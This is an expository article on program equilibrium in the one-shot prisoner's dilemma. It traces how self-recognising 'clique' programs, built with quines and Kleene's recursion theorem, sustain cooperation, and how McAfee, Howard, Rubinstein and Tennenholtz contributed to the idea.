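- **Always defect** is a best reply to itself, but the clique program does equally well against it. Always-defect then earns 1 against the clique program, while the clique program earns 2 against itself, so the second condition fails.
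- **The clique program** earns 2 against itself, and the others earn 1 or 0 against it. No other strategy does equally well, so the second condition has nothing to exclude.

When players in a large population are paired at random, the clique program's average payoff exceeds that of always-defect by its share of the population, so its advantage grows as it spreads. For example, if 1 per cent of a population of defectors changes to the clique program, those players average 1.01 points a game and the remaining defectors average 1.

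The clique program is the only stable strategy here because the table contains only one program of its kind. In the full language, a clique program with a different spelling is just as stable once a population has adopted it, and so are some much less cooperative programs. For example, "IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(0.1, 0.9) ELSE DO(0, 1)" cooperates with a copy only one time in ten. Two copies earn 1.1 each on average, and any program with a different text earns at most 1 against them. A few clique programs could not invade this population, even though everyone in it would earn 2 if they all switched to the clique program together.

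The outcome a population reaches therefore depends on the available programs and on where it starts. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from a set of eight programs, which included always-cooperate, always-defect and several programs that search for proofs about their opponents, but not the clique program. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population started from a random mixture and ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations ended in full cooperation.

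## How can a program recognise its own copy?

The clique program needs its own text to compare with its opponent's. It cannot simply store that text, because no program can contain a complete copy of itself together with the instructions for using it. Suppose the stored copy has 1,000 characters and the comparison instructions have another 50. The whole program then has 1,050 characters, so the copy is 50 characters too short. Adding the missing 50 to the copy makes the program 1,100 characters long, and the copy is still 50 short.

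Rubinstein raises the difficulty of recognising a copy for a machine that receives its opponent's description but not its own. A programmer can avoid this difficulty by using a language that gives the program its own text, or by writing a program that rebuilds its text from a stored part.

### When the language supplies the text

In Tennenholtz's language, a program can recognise its own copy with the condition "P1 = P2". The computer already has every submitted program as a file, so the condition only has to name the two files. Each name is two characters long, however long the file is, so the program doesn't need to contain a copy of either file. Tennenholtz remarks that any programmer can easily write a program that reads itself as a file and prints the content.

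This method works only if the computer supplies the right file. Rubinstein chose not to assume that a player has access to its own description. He thought the assumption would make no essential difference to his results but would be less natural. His program and Howard's need only the opponent's text.

### Text that reproduces itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and produces a copy of its own text as its only output. The writer Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. An online lesson, *The Recursion Theorem*, explains the method with an instruction in English. This shorter instruction works in the same way:

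```
Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"
```

Someone who follows the instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and then again inside them. The result is the whole instruction, including its quoted part.

The quoted part is only half of the instruction, so it fits inside. The reader can rebuild the whole instruction by copying the quoted part twice, once without quotation marks to produce the words to be followed, and once with them to produce the quoted part itself.

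### Howard's algorithm

The same method works for checking a text instead of writing one. Howard gives an algorithm in English that consists of 74 words of instructions, followed by the same 74 words in quotation marks. The instructions amount to this:

1. Check that the other algorithm opens with the words quoted below.
2. Check that everything after that opening is the same words again, in quotation marks.
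3. If it passes both checks, declare the two algorithms the same. Otherwise, declare them different.

A final phrase introduces the quoted words. If A stands for all 74 words, the whole algorithm is A followed by "A". The next table shows what happens when the algorithm reads an identical text, and when it reads texts in which someone has changed the opening word "Read" to "Reed".

| Text that the algorithm reads | Does it open with A? | Is the rest A in quotation marks? | Verdict |
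|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Yes | Yes | Same |
| "Reed" in the plain part only | No | Not needed | Different |
| "Reed" in the quoted part only | Yes | No | Different |
| "Reed" in both parts | No | Not needed | Different |

The last row shows why the algorithm has to compare a text with its own quoted words. The two halves of the text in that row match each other, but neither matches A. If the algorithm checked only whether the halves matched, it would accept any text followed by itself in quotation marks. An opponent could then submit "Defect" followed by the same word in quotation marks, and the algorithm would declare it the same.

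### The same idea in BASIC

Howard's appendix gives the algorithm as a working program in BASIC, a simple programming language. The program has 37 numbered lines. The first 18, numbered 10 to 180, are instructions. The next 18, numbered 190 to 360, repeat those instructions with the word DATA in front of each. The last line, 370, is END.

BASIC treats the instructions in a DATA line as stored text and does not carry them out. The program can fetch this text one item at a time with the command READ, and go back to the first item with RESTORE.

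The program goes through its 18 stored items twice. For each item, it works out what the next line of its own text should be and compares the result with the next line of the opponent's program. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of the item, which gives an instruction line. On the second pass, it puts a line number and the word DATA in front, which gives a DATA line. Three of the items show the pattern:

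| Stored item | Line built on the first pass | Line built on the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| `linenum = 0` | `10 linenum = 0` | `190 DATA linenum = 0` |
| `RESTORE` | `50 RESTORE` | `230 DATA RESTORE` |
| `STOP` | `180 STOP` | `360 DATA STOP` |

The item STOP marks the end of each pass. After the second pass, the program builds line 370 separately and compares it too. At the first line that doesn't match, the program prints "Different Program" and stops. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program". If only line 190 differs, for example, the first 18 comparisons succeed and the nineteenth fails. The program never has its whole text in memory as a single item, because it needs only one line at a time.

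The program has to compare the DATA lines too, because they determine which program it recognises. Howard's rules for his imaginary tournament therefore count any stored data a program uses as part of the program.

To make this program play the prisoner's dilemma, a programmer would replace the printed messages with actions. The messages are in lines 100, 160 and 170, so the programmer would also have to change lines 280, 340 and 350, which store the text of those three lines.

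Suppose a player takes the finished program and changes only line 170, so that it defects when the texts match. Her DATA lines still describe the original, so her program recognises the original and defects against it. But the original finds a difference at line 170 and defects too, so each player gets 1. Her program can also no longer recognise its own copy, because its DATA lines describe the original instead.

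### A shorter version

In a language that can join pieces of text, the clique program takes five lines:

```
s = "
me = 's = ' + QUOTE(s) + s
IF opponent = me THEN cooperate ELSE defect"
me = 's = ' + QUOTE(s) + s
IF opponent = me THEN cooperate ELSE defect
```

Here `opponent` is the text of the opponent's program, the plus sign joins pieces of text, and QUOTE puts double quotation marks around a text. The computer carries out the program as follows:

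1. The first three lines store a text under the name s. It consists of a line break and an exact copy of the last two lines.
2. The fourth line joins three pieces: the characters `s = `, the stored text in quotation marks, and the stored text without them. Together they make up the whole program, which the computer stores under the name `me`.
3. The last line compares the result with the opponent's text and selects an action.

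The program has 148 characters, counting each line break as one, and its stored text has 71. The program stores less than half of itself, but it can build the rest. The stored text comes first, rather than last as in Howard's program, because this program has to store the text before it can use it.

Tennenholtz's language needs the names P1, P2 and MY PROGRAM because it has no commands for building text in this way.

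Rubinstein follows Howard's idea in his own self-recognising machine, which has four commands. It works on a tape, which serves as its memory:

1. Write a stored copy of commands 2, 3 and 4 on the tape.
2. Check that the opponent's machine has four commands, and that the last three match the tape.
3. Check that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write on the tape, followed by the text now on the tape.
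4. Print C if both checks succeed, and D otherwise.

Howard's algorithm, the BASIC program and Rubinstein's machine all use the stored text twice, once to check the opponent's working instructions and once to check the opponent's stored copy. The comparison is so strict that a one-word mistake in Rubinstein's book makes it fail. As printed, command 3 looks for the phrase "Write this text on the tape", but the stored copy of command 3 has "Write this on the tape". Taken literally, the machine would print D when it met its own copy, because the copy's third command would not match the tape. Deleting the word "text" corrects the mistake.

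Rubinstein also gives a one-sentence version of the idea that needs no quotation marks around its stored part. The sentence consists of an instruction, the word "is", and the same instruction again. The instruction contains "is" twice, so the "is" that joins the two copies is the third. A machine can find the copies by counting to the third "is" and checking what comes before and after it.

### The second recursion theorem

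These constructions show that particular languages can express a self-recognising program, and a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that every general-purpose language can. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states the theorem this way: for every task that takes a program text and some other input, there is a program R that receives only the other input and performs the task on that input and R's own text.

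A programmer can therefore write "the text of this program" in an instruction, even if the language has no term like MY PROGRAM. Fenner explains that the finished program begins its run by constructing a copy of its own text. One of Fenner's exercises for students is to write a program that prints "That's me!" if a file matches its source code exactly, and "Nope, not me" otherwise.

The formal version replaces program texts with numbers. Each program has a code number, and a fixed procedure converts the text into the number and back. Let {e}(x) be the output of program number e on input x. The second recursion theorem states that for every computable function f of two numbers, there is a number z such that, for every x,

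{z}(x) = f(z, x).

If f gives no result for some x, neither does program z. The left side is what program z does, and the right side is a calculation that can use z, the program's own number.

Moschovakis (2010) notes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short paper. The proof uses a computable function S that fills in one of a program's inputs in advance. If program e takes two inputs, S(e, y) is the number of a program that already has y as its first input and needs only the second, so {S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x).

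Now let e be the number of a program that takes two inputs, t and x, and computes f(S(t, t), x). Let z be S(e, e). Then

{z}(x) = {S(e, e)}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

The first and last steps replace one name for z with the other. The second uses the definition of S, and the third uses the definition of program e.

S(e, e) corresponds to an instruction followed by the same instruction in quotation marks. The instruction is program e, and the quoted copy is e's own number, filled in as data. When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the property of S.

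Nakayama uses the theorem to prove that a self-recognising program exists without writing one out. Let f(x, y) be C if x = y and D if x ≠ y. This function is computable because a program can always decide whether two code numbers are equal. The theorem then gives a program x for which

{x}(y) = C if y = x, and {x}(y) = D if y ≠ x.

When this program receives its opponent's number y, it cooperates if y is its own number and defects otherwise, so it is a clique program. The theorem gives infinitely many such numbers, each for a program that cooperates only with its own copy.

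Nakayama proves the result for any relation between code numbers that a program can decide, and equality is the simplest example. The proof does not cover functional equivalence, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike.

The theorem also has a version for two programs, in which each can use both texts. Howard mentions that one could adapt his algorithm to produce programs P and Q that recognise each other but not themselves, so that P cooperates only with Q and Q only with P. If player 1 submits P and player 2 submits Q, both cooperate and get 2. Either player would get at most 1 by switching to another program, so this pair is also an equilibrium, although two copies of P would defect against each other. Howard compares it to symbiosis, in which two unrelated species help each other.

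### Why comparison finishes and mutual simulation may not

The clique program always finishes, even if the opponent's program would run forever, because it compares the two programs' texts without running the opponent's program. It builds its own text in a fixed number of steps, then compares it with the opponent's until it finds a difference or reaches the end. Howard's BASIC program needs at most 37 comparisons.

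A program could instead predict the opponent's action by simulating what the opponent's program does when given the first program's text, and then choose its own action accordingly. Howard considers this approach before he introduces the self-recognising program. If both players submit a program that simulates the opponent and copies its action, each simulation starts another and has to wait for it, so none of them produces an action. The 2004 language rules out this infinite regress. Rubinstein describes the same problem, as do Barasz and colleagues.

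A program can refer to its own text without causing the regress. The clique program does this, but it only compares its text with another. Fenner asks students what happens if a program instead obtains its own text and runs it on the input it was given. The run begins with another run of the same program, which begins with another, and never ends. The recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text but doesn't guarantee that running the text will produce a result.

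The problem may not arise if only one of the two programs simulates the other. When the copying program meets the clique program, it simulates the clique program comparing their texts. The comparison finishes and the texts differ, so the clique program defects and the copying program does the same.

The copying program would be safe if it could check in advance whether a simulation would finish, but Rubinstein shows that no machine can make this check correctly for every opponent. Suppose some machine M could always predict whether an opponent would halt when given M's text. Someone could then build an opponent that obtains its own text, works out M's prediction about it, and makes that prediction wrong by running forever if M predicts it will halt and halting if M predicts it will run forever.

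A time limit stops the regress but does not produce cooperation. Howard suggests a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's action if the simulation has finished, and otherwise defects. Suppose two copies of this program meet, and assume that simulating a step takes at least one step. A copy that simulated the other's entire run and then selected an action would take more steps than the other. But the two copies take the same number of steps, so neither can finish simulating the other. Both reach the limit and defect, however large N is.

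Raising one player's limit does not help. If player 1's limit is a million steps and player 2's is a thousand, player 2's program reaches its limit first and defects. Player 1's program can then finish its simulation, and it copies the defection. Two clique programs, by contrast, cooperate as soon as they have compared their texts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that simulation can also lead to cooperation if a program sometimes acts without simulating.

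## Who had described this program before 2004?

Tennenholtz was at least the fourth author to describe the clique program. The economist R. Preston McAfee had described it in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits all four with the same program and calls it the earliest cooperative program equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma. The four authors built different theories around it.

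### Binmore's proposal and McAfee's paper

The clique program needs a setting in which players can read each other's programs. Howard credits this idea to Binmore, who described types written on foreheads, an image Rubinstein later borrowed. In Howard's account, the foreheads carry Gödel numbers, the code numbers of the players' programs. In a 1987 article that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore suggested that players represented by Turing machines could exchange Gödel numbers before the game begins.

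Binmore did not think this would lead rational players to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that his analysis rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Binmore wanted a theory of rational play to also cover opponents who reason badly. Otherwise, he wrote, a rational player might resemble a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. The clique program does exploit one kind of bad play, unconditional cooperation.

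McAfee, at the University of Western Ontario, applied a self-recognising program to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984). Howard discovered the paper just before his own article went to press and added a note saying that McAfee had independently established the result and its application to the prisoner's dilemma. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, whereas McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, the branch of logic to which Kleene's theorem belongs.

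### Howard's model of the argument from similarity

Howard wanted to clarify Rapoport's argument that rational players will reason alike and should therefore cooperate. Rapoport had not pressed the argument strongly, and he later supported a different solution. Hofstadter revived Rapoport's original argument in 1983 and called such reasoning "superrationality".

The argument seems to require that one player's choice necessitates the other's, which raises questions about free will, determinism and backwards causation. Howard decided not to discuss these questions and built a model with computer programs in place of people, a method he had used in 1975 for a problem about statistical inference. In the ordinary argument, the players know each other to be rational, but Howard thought this assumption was unclear without a definition of "rational". In his model, the players know each other's algorithms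 instead.

A program can then check the statement "my opponent is similar to me", as MIRROR does. Biologists had already suggested that individuals may cooperate when they recognise a close relative, or someone they are playing repeatedly. Howard presented recognising an opponent's algorithm as a third possibility.

J. Graaskamp had entered an earlier program in Axelrod's tournament for the repeated game. It tried to recognise a copy of itself from how its opponent played the first 56 moves, without reading the opponent's text. This method cannot be used in a game played only once, because there are no earlier moves to examine.

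Howard argued from the scores in his imaginary tournament and from the failure of invading programs. He did not define a game in which the players' moves are programs, or describe two copies of MIRROR as a Nash equilibrium. In a footnote, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge say that Howard in fact shows that a program can recognise itself. This describes his BASIC program, which only prints a verdict, but it omits his argument about invaders. That argument already contains the main reason why the clique program is an equilibrium, namely that a player who uses a different program meets defection.

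### Rubinstein's machine game

Rubinstein asked whether a machine could always choose the best reply to the action its opponent's machine selects. The answer depends on the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma such a machine exists, because it can defect every time.

He then defined, for any two-player base game G, a "machine game" in which each player i chooses a machine mᵢ instead of an action. This machine receives the description of the other player's machine, mⱼ, and selects the action mᵢ(mⱼ) in G. His machine game is therefore a two-player program game.

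Rubinstein wrote m* for a machine that cooperates if and only if its opponent is also m*. He stated that (m*, m*) is an equilibrium of the machine game and that both players cooperate in this equilibrium, although defection is dominant in G. Tennenholtz published this result as Theorem 1 six years later.

Rubinstein also generalised the result. He called a pair of actions *enforceable* if each player has an action that prevents the other from getting more than the pair gives the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is enforceable because a player who defects holds the other to at most 1, which is less than the 2 each gets when both cooperate. Mutual defection is enforceable too. An outcome in which only one player cooperates is not, because the cooperator gets 0 and could always get at least 1 by defecting.

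According to Rubinstein, every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. He left the proof to the reader, with an exercise about constructing two machines that recognise each other. The machines can have different descriptions, which is useful when the players must take different actions.

Some Turing machines never halt, and others halt with an output that is not an action. Rubinstein assigned each player a default action for these cases. He admitted that this was arbitrary, since an ordinary description of a game does not include a default action.

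### What Tennenholtz cited

The manuscript of Tennenholtz's paper has 16 references. They include a 1986 article by Rubinstein about simple machines that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not McAfee's paper, J. V. Howard's article, Binmore's article or Rubinstein's 1998 book. Nothing in the manuscript indicates that Tennenholtz knew of the earlier machine game.

The research he did cite concerns a different use of machines. For example, Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players can come close to full cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length if their machines have limited memory. As Rubinstein explains it, the players use their first few moves to send and confirm coded messages, and if one player fails to repeat a message correctly, the other defects from then on. Handling the messages uses up memory that a machine would need to count the rounds and defect near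 the end.

Neyman's machines respond to their opponents' moves but cannot read their opponents' descriptions, so his argument requires many rounds. Tennenholtz was right to call his own work a "totally different connection" between computing and game theory when comparing it with this research, but that description would not have fitted a comparison with Rubinstein's machine game.

Tennenholtz also wrote that program equilibrium gives a rigorous way to implement conditional moves "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson". For this he cites only the prisoner's dilemma entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a footnote, and that entry discusses two people named Howard. One of them, Nigel Howard, ranked conditional strategies in levels and found that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once one player can respond to the other's conditional strategy. Peter Danielson designed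 agents as programs that can read and run one another. One of these approximates the rule of cooperating only with opponents that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected.

A 2008 version of the entry mentions J. V. Howard only in parentheses, for an earlier and "enlightening" discussion of Danielson's viewpoint. Tennenholtz probably meant Nigel Howard, whose conditional strategies the entry describes at length, but the surname alone could refer to either.

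### What was new in 2004

The next table compares the three published works. It omits McAfee's unpublished paper, which later authors describe only briefly.

| | Howard, 1988 | Rubinstein, 1998 | Tennenholtz, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | An imaginary tournament | A game in which players choose machines | A game in which players choose programs |
| Argument for cooperation | Scores and the failure of invaders | Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
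| Language | BASIC | Turing machines | A small language with a formal grammar |
| Programs that might not halt | A limit on time or steps | A default action | None, because the language has no loops |
| Random actions | Not used | Not used | Allowed |
| Players in each game | Two | Two | Any number |
| Outcomes supported | Mutual cooperation | Every enforceable pair of actions | All feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimax payoff |

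The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

Both the clique program and the statement that two copies of it form an equilibrium predate 2004. Tennenholtz contributed the term "program equilibrium", a definition for any number of players, and a precisely specified set of programs that always halt. He also allowed programs to choose actions at random, which makes more payoffs possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Rubinstein's enforceable outcomes give the players 2 each or 1 each. With random actions, they can also get 1.5 each by cooperating half the time, if their programs defect against any other text.

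With more than two players, a program has to identify which player submitted a different one before it can choose the right punishment. Tennenholtz wrote a program that does this by comparing each submitted text with its own. He used it to prove exactly which payoffs are possible in equilibrium, whereas Rubinstein had stated only that enforceable outcomes are possible.

Tennenholtz's model is narrower than Rubinstein's in one respect, because Rubinstein's Turing machines can do more with an opponent's description than compare it with another text.

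Later authors divide the credit differently. Duclaux and colleagues write that Tennenholtz first introduced the setting in which programs read one another and make conditional commitments, but Rubinstein had already defined such a game. LaVictoire and colleagues credit McAfee and Howard with the program, and Tennenholtz with observing that it gives a Nash equilibrium when players choose code. They do not cite Rubinstein's book, which contains the same observation.

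The abstract of Oesterheld's 2018 article mentions only Tennenholtz. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld credits McAfee and Howard with first showing that reading each other's code allows new equilibrium outcomes, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with introducing program games. This later account fits the published works best.

### The program's names

Tennenholtz did not name the program and only called it "tricky". Oesterheld calls the equilibrium "Cooperate with Copies". Researchers who study programs that prove things about each other most often call the program CliqueBot, a name from the 2014 papers by Barasz, LaVictoire and four colleagues. They chose it because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of agents identical to itself. They also named the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot.

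CliqueBot is a design that programmers can implement in many ways. McAfee's and Howard's programs are both CliqueBots, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the two programs would have defected against each other because their source code was different.

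## What did the result change in game theory, and what did it leave intact?

Two clique programs cooperate even though defection strictly dominates cooperation in the base game, where players choose actions. The two results are consistent because the cooperative equilibrium exists in the program game, where players choose programs.

### What dominance still implies

The dominance argument compares player 1's two actions while player 2's action stays the same, and programs do not affect this comparison. If player 1 could change the action her clique program had selected without changing player 2's, she would get 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore still not a Nash equilibrium of the base game. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that program equilibria can produce any Nash equilibrium of the base game, as well as some combinations of actions that are not Nash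 equilibria.

In the program game, player 1 compares the programs she could submit while player 2's program stays the same. If player 2 has submitted the clique program, no program she submits will lead him to cooperate while she defects, the only outcome that would give her more than 2.

The programmer's choice is an ordinary best response to the other player's program, as in the definition of program equilibrium in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). She does not have to believe that the other programmer will decide as she does, which Rapoport's argument requires.

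### Other routes to cooperation

Game theorists already knew several ways to make cooperation stable. Each adds something to the base game.

In a repeated game, a player who defects today can lose payoffs in later rounds. The clique program works without later rounds because it compares the texts before anyone acts and can punish a player who submitted a different text in the same round. Tennenholtz remarks that programs bring to one-shot games the ideas behind the "folk theorems", which describe the payoffs players can sustain in repeated games.

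Limits on the players' machines can make cooperation possible in a game of known length. In Rubinstein's example, two players choose in each of T periods whether to stop or continue. If both continue, each gets 3 for that period and the game goes on. If both stop, each gets 1. If only one stops, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. With unlimited machines, both stop in the first period. If each machine has fewer than T internal states, it cannot count to T, so neither player can plan to stop in exactly the last period. Continuing to the end then also becomes an equilibrium.

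This method works because the players can't count far enough, so it can't help in a single round. When T is 1, Rubinstein's game is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a machine with one state can stop in the first period. The clique program doesn't need a limit on what the players can compute.

An outside party can instead change the payoffs. Tennenholtz's 2008 paper *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes a mediator who cannot punish anyone but can be relied on to make promised payments. Suppose two users each choose between a fast and a slow machine. A user gets 6 alone on the fast machine, 4 alone on the slow one, and half as much when sharing. The mediator promises to pay user 1 10 if both choose the fast machine, and to pay user 2 the same if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now best for user 1 whatever user 2 does, and the slow one is best for user 2 whatever user 1 does,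 so they choose different machines and the mediator pays nothing.

If a mediator's promises of payment end up costing nothing, they can only lead to outcomes that are already Nash equilibria, so they cannot produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 point when both cooperate, to match the 3 points a player could get by defecting. The clique program does not change the payoffs of any outcome.

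In another arrangement from the same paper, the mediator acts for the players. If both ask it to act, it cooperates for both. If only one asks, it defects for that player. The payoffs are the same as in Nakayama's three-program game, with "use the mediator" in place of the clique program. But the players only have to accept the mediator's ready-made protocol, whereas in the program game they have to write the condition themselves, in the same words.

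Contracts also make one party's commitment depend on the other's. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a real estate office with many contract forms. The buyer and seller can each sign any form, but the sale takes place only if they sign the same one. Similarly, two clique programs cooperate only if their texts match. But a party who signs an ordinary contract can still break it and face a court, whereas a program selects the action itself.

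A correlation device draws a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately advises each player to take her part in it. The players are free to ignore the advice. It cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always gains a point by defecting. Kalai and colleagues explain that once a player has received her message, she cannot affect what the others do. By changing a conditional commitment, however, she may change their actions as well as her own.

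Their closest parallel to the clique program is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. A flexible lawyer relies on knowing the other lawyer's type, just as the clique program relies on reading the other program's text.

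### Why strategies cannot be arbitrary responses to strategies

This example has only a few types of lawyer. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) proves that no game can let the players see each other's strategies without restricting what those strategies can be.

Wärneryd starts from a game that Gauthier proposed, in which each player adopts one of two visible dispositions. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximizer" always defects. Two constrained maximizers each get a payoff of 2, and the players in any other pair each get 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to be constrained maximizers.

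Wärneryd asks why other dispositions are left out. A player could also cooperate with both kinds of opponent, or only with straightforward maximizers, which makes four dispositions. But the original two don't specify what to do against the two new ones. Completing them creates still more dispositions, which then have to be accounted for in the same way, without end.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, which specifies an action for every situation that could arise. If a player sees her opponent's strategy before she acts, each strategy he might have is a separate situation. Let A be the set of actions and S the set of strategies. Each strategy is then a function from S to A. If players may use every such function, S has to satisfy

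S = {s : S → A}.

The set of strategies must be the set of all ways of responding to its own members, which is impossible when there are at least two actions. For example, suppose the complete list consists of always cooperating, always defecting, and a clique strategy that cooperates only with itself. Each of the first three rows gives one strategy's responses to all three strategies.

| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against clique |
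|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | **C** | C | C |
| Always defect | D | **D** | D |
| Clique | D | D | **C** |
| Missing strategy | D | C | D |

The bold entries on the diagonal (C, D, C) show what each strategy does against itself. The last row reverses all three, giving D, C, D. The strategy in that row is not on the list, because it treats each listed strategy differently from how that strategy treats itself. For example, it defects against "always cooperate", which cooperates with itself.

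Adding the missing strategy does not complete the list, because all four strategies must now include a response to it. If the new strategy defects against itself, the diagonal becomes C, D, C, D. Switching each entry gives D, C, D, C, which is also missing from the list.

Wärneryd's proof applies the same step to any set S, finite or infinite. Let s′ be a strategy that responds to each s in S with some action other than s(s), the action that s takes against itself. s′ cannot belong to S, because it would then have to respond to itself with an action other than the one it takes against itself. The only exception is a game with a single action, where s′ has no other action to take and a set containing one strategy satisfies the equation.

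The diagonal argument also accounts for Rubinstein's counting problem. The set of responses to types always has a larger cardinality, or size, than the set of types.

Random actions do not remove the problem, although they allow a strategy to be its own opposite by cooperating with itself half the time. For example, a strategy that always cooperates with strategies that cooperate with themselves less than half the time, and always defects against all others, has no consistent way to treat itself. If it cooperated with itself less than half the time, it would have to cooperate always, and if it cooperated with itself at least half the time, it would have to defect always.

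This also exposes a gap in the informal case for conditional cooperation. A player who defects against every strategy except her own seems to be in equilibrium with her copy, whatever other strategies are available. Wärneryd calls this argument misleading because a Nash equilibrium is a best choice from a set of strategies, and the argument leaves that set undefined.

### How programs avoid the contradiction

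A programming language provides the missing set, which is all the texts the language permits. The equation S = {s : S → A} would also require every function from programs to actions to have a program, but most do not.

A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians call a set countable if its members can be listed this way. The possible responses to these programs are not countable. Given any numbered list of responses, one can reverse the first response's action towards program 1, the second's towards program 2, and so on, to get a response that is not on the list. Only countably many responses have programs, so players cannot use the rest.

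One of the unavailable responses is "do the opposite of what the other program does against its own copy". In a language where every program halts and selects a definite action, this clearly means defecting against the clique program, which cooperates with its copy, and cooperating with the always-defect program. But a program that followed this instruction would, on meeting its own copy, have to defect if it cooperated and cooperate if it defected, so no such program exists in the language. Someone outside the game could still work out the required response to any program by running that program on its own text.

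If the language allows programs that never halt, a player can write a program instructed to do the opposite of what its opponent does, but the program will not always carry out that instruction. It simulates how the opponent's program would respond to its text, then reverses the result. When it meets its copy, each simulates the other without end. If the rules assign defection to a program that never halts, both copies defect. There is no contradiction, because neither copy obtained a result to reverse.

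*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives an example that uses proofs instead of simulation. ContrarianBot is meant to do the opposite of its opponent, so it defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if it finds none. If it found such a proof when playing its copy, the copy would find the same proof, both would defect, and the proof would be false. If the proof system proves only true statements, neither program can find such a proof, so both cooperate instead of doing the opposite of each other.

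Kalai and colleagues avoid the equation without using programs. They start with a set of commitment devices and a table that gives both players' actions for every pair of devices. The table doesn't have to contain every conceivable response. Each device responds to the opponent's device, never to the action that device selects.

They explain the difference with two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means what the competitor finally charges, each shop has to charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible. If it means the advertised price, both shops charge $450. The clique program likewise responds to the other program's text.

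The argument that Wärneryd criticised becomes sound once a language has defined the alternatives. Theorem 1 then requires only that the clique program be permitted, because that program defects against every other text, however many there are. Wärneryd's own solution limits what players can observe about each other's strategies rather than which responses they can choose.

### Which payoffs programs can sustain

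Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 extends the result to every base game with finitely many players and actions. It states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by acting independently, with or without randomising. To sustain such payoffs, the players submit the same text, which lists an action for each of them and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player submits a different text, the others' programs hold that player to the minimax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y, their expected payoffs are 1 + 2y − x and 1 + 2x − y. Full cooperation gives each player 2, but the players can also sustain x = 1/2 and y = 1, which gives player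 1 a payoff of 2.5 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

The players randomize independently, so they cannot reach some payoffs that both would prefer. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. They would average 5 each if they could take turns fighting, but they play only once. If each fights with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 3.125 when p is 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for a variant with two ways of fighting.

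They close this gap by letting the players randomise when they choose their devices. For example, both players could sign a contract and each add the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and otherwise they do the reverse. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the other picks, so each has an expected payoff of 5. A player who refuses the contract faces an opponent who fights, and gets at most 2.

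Researchers now use Theorem 2 as a benchmark for other kinds of program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports a "huge gap" between the theorem's payoffs and those researchers had previously obtained with programs that simulate one another.

### Is this still the prisoner's dilemma?

Players who can read each other's programs are no longer in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and nothing in Theorem 1 contradicts this. The same is true of players in a repeated game or a game with a mediator. The program game keeps the original payoffs and the single round, but it changes what a player can commit to and what her commitment can depend on.

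The program game also keeps the base game as an option. Kalai and colleagues call a set of commitment devices "voluntary" if each player can still choose any action unconditionally, and if the opponent's device cannot respond to which action she chose this way. Tennenholtz's language meets this standard in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. A player can submit DO(1, 0) or DO(0, 1), and no opposing program can treat the two differently, because it cannot quote either text. If the language allowed quotation, an opposing program could tell them apart, and the game would no longer be voluntary in this sense.

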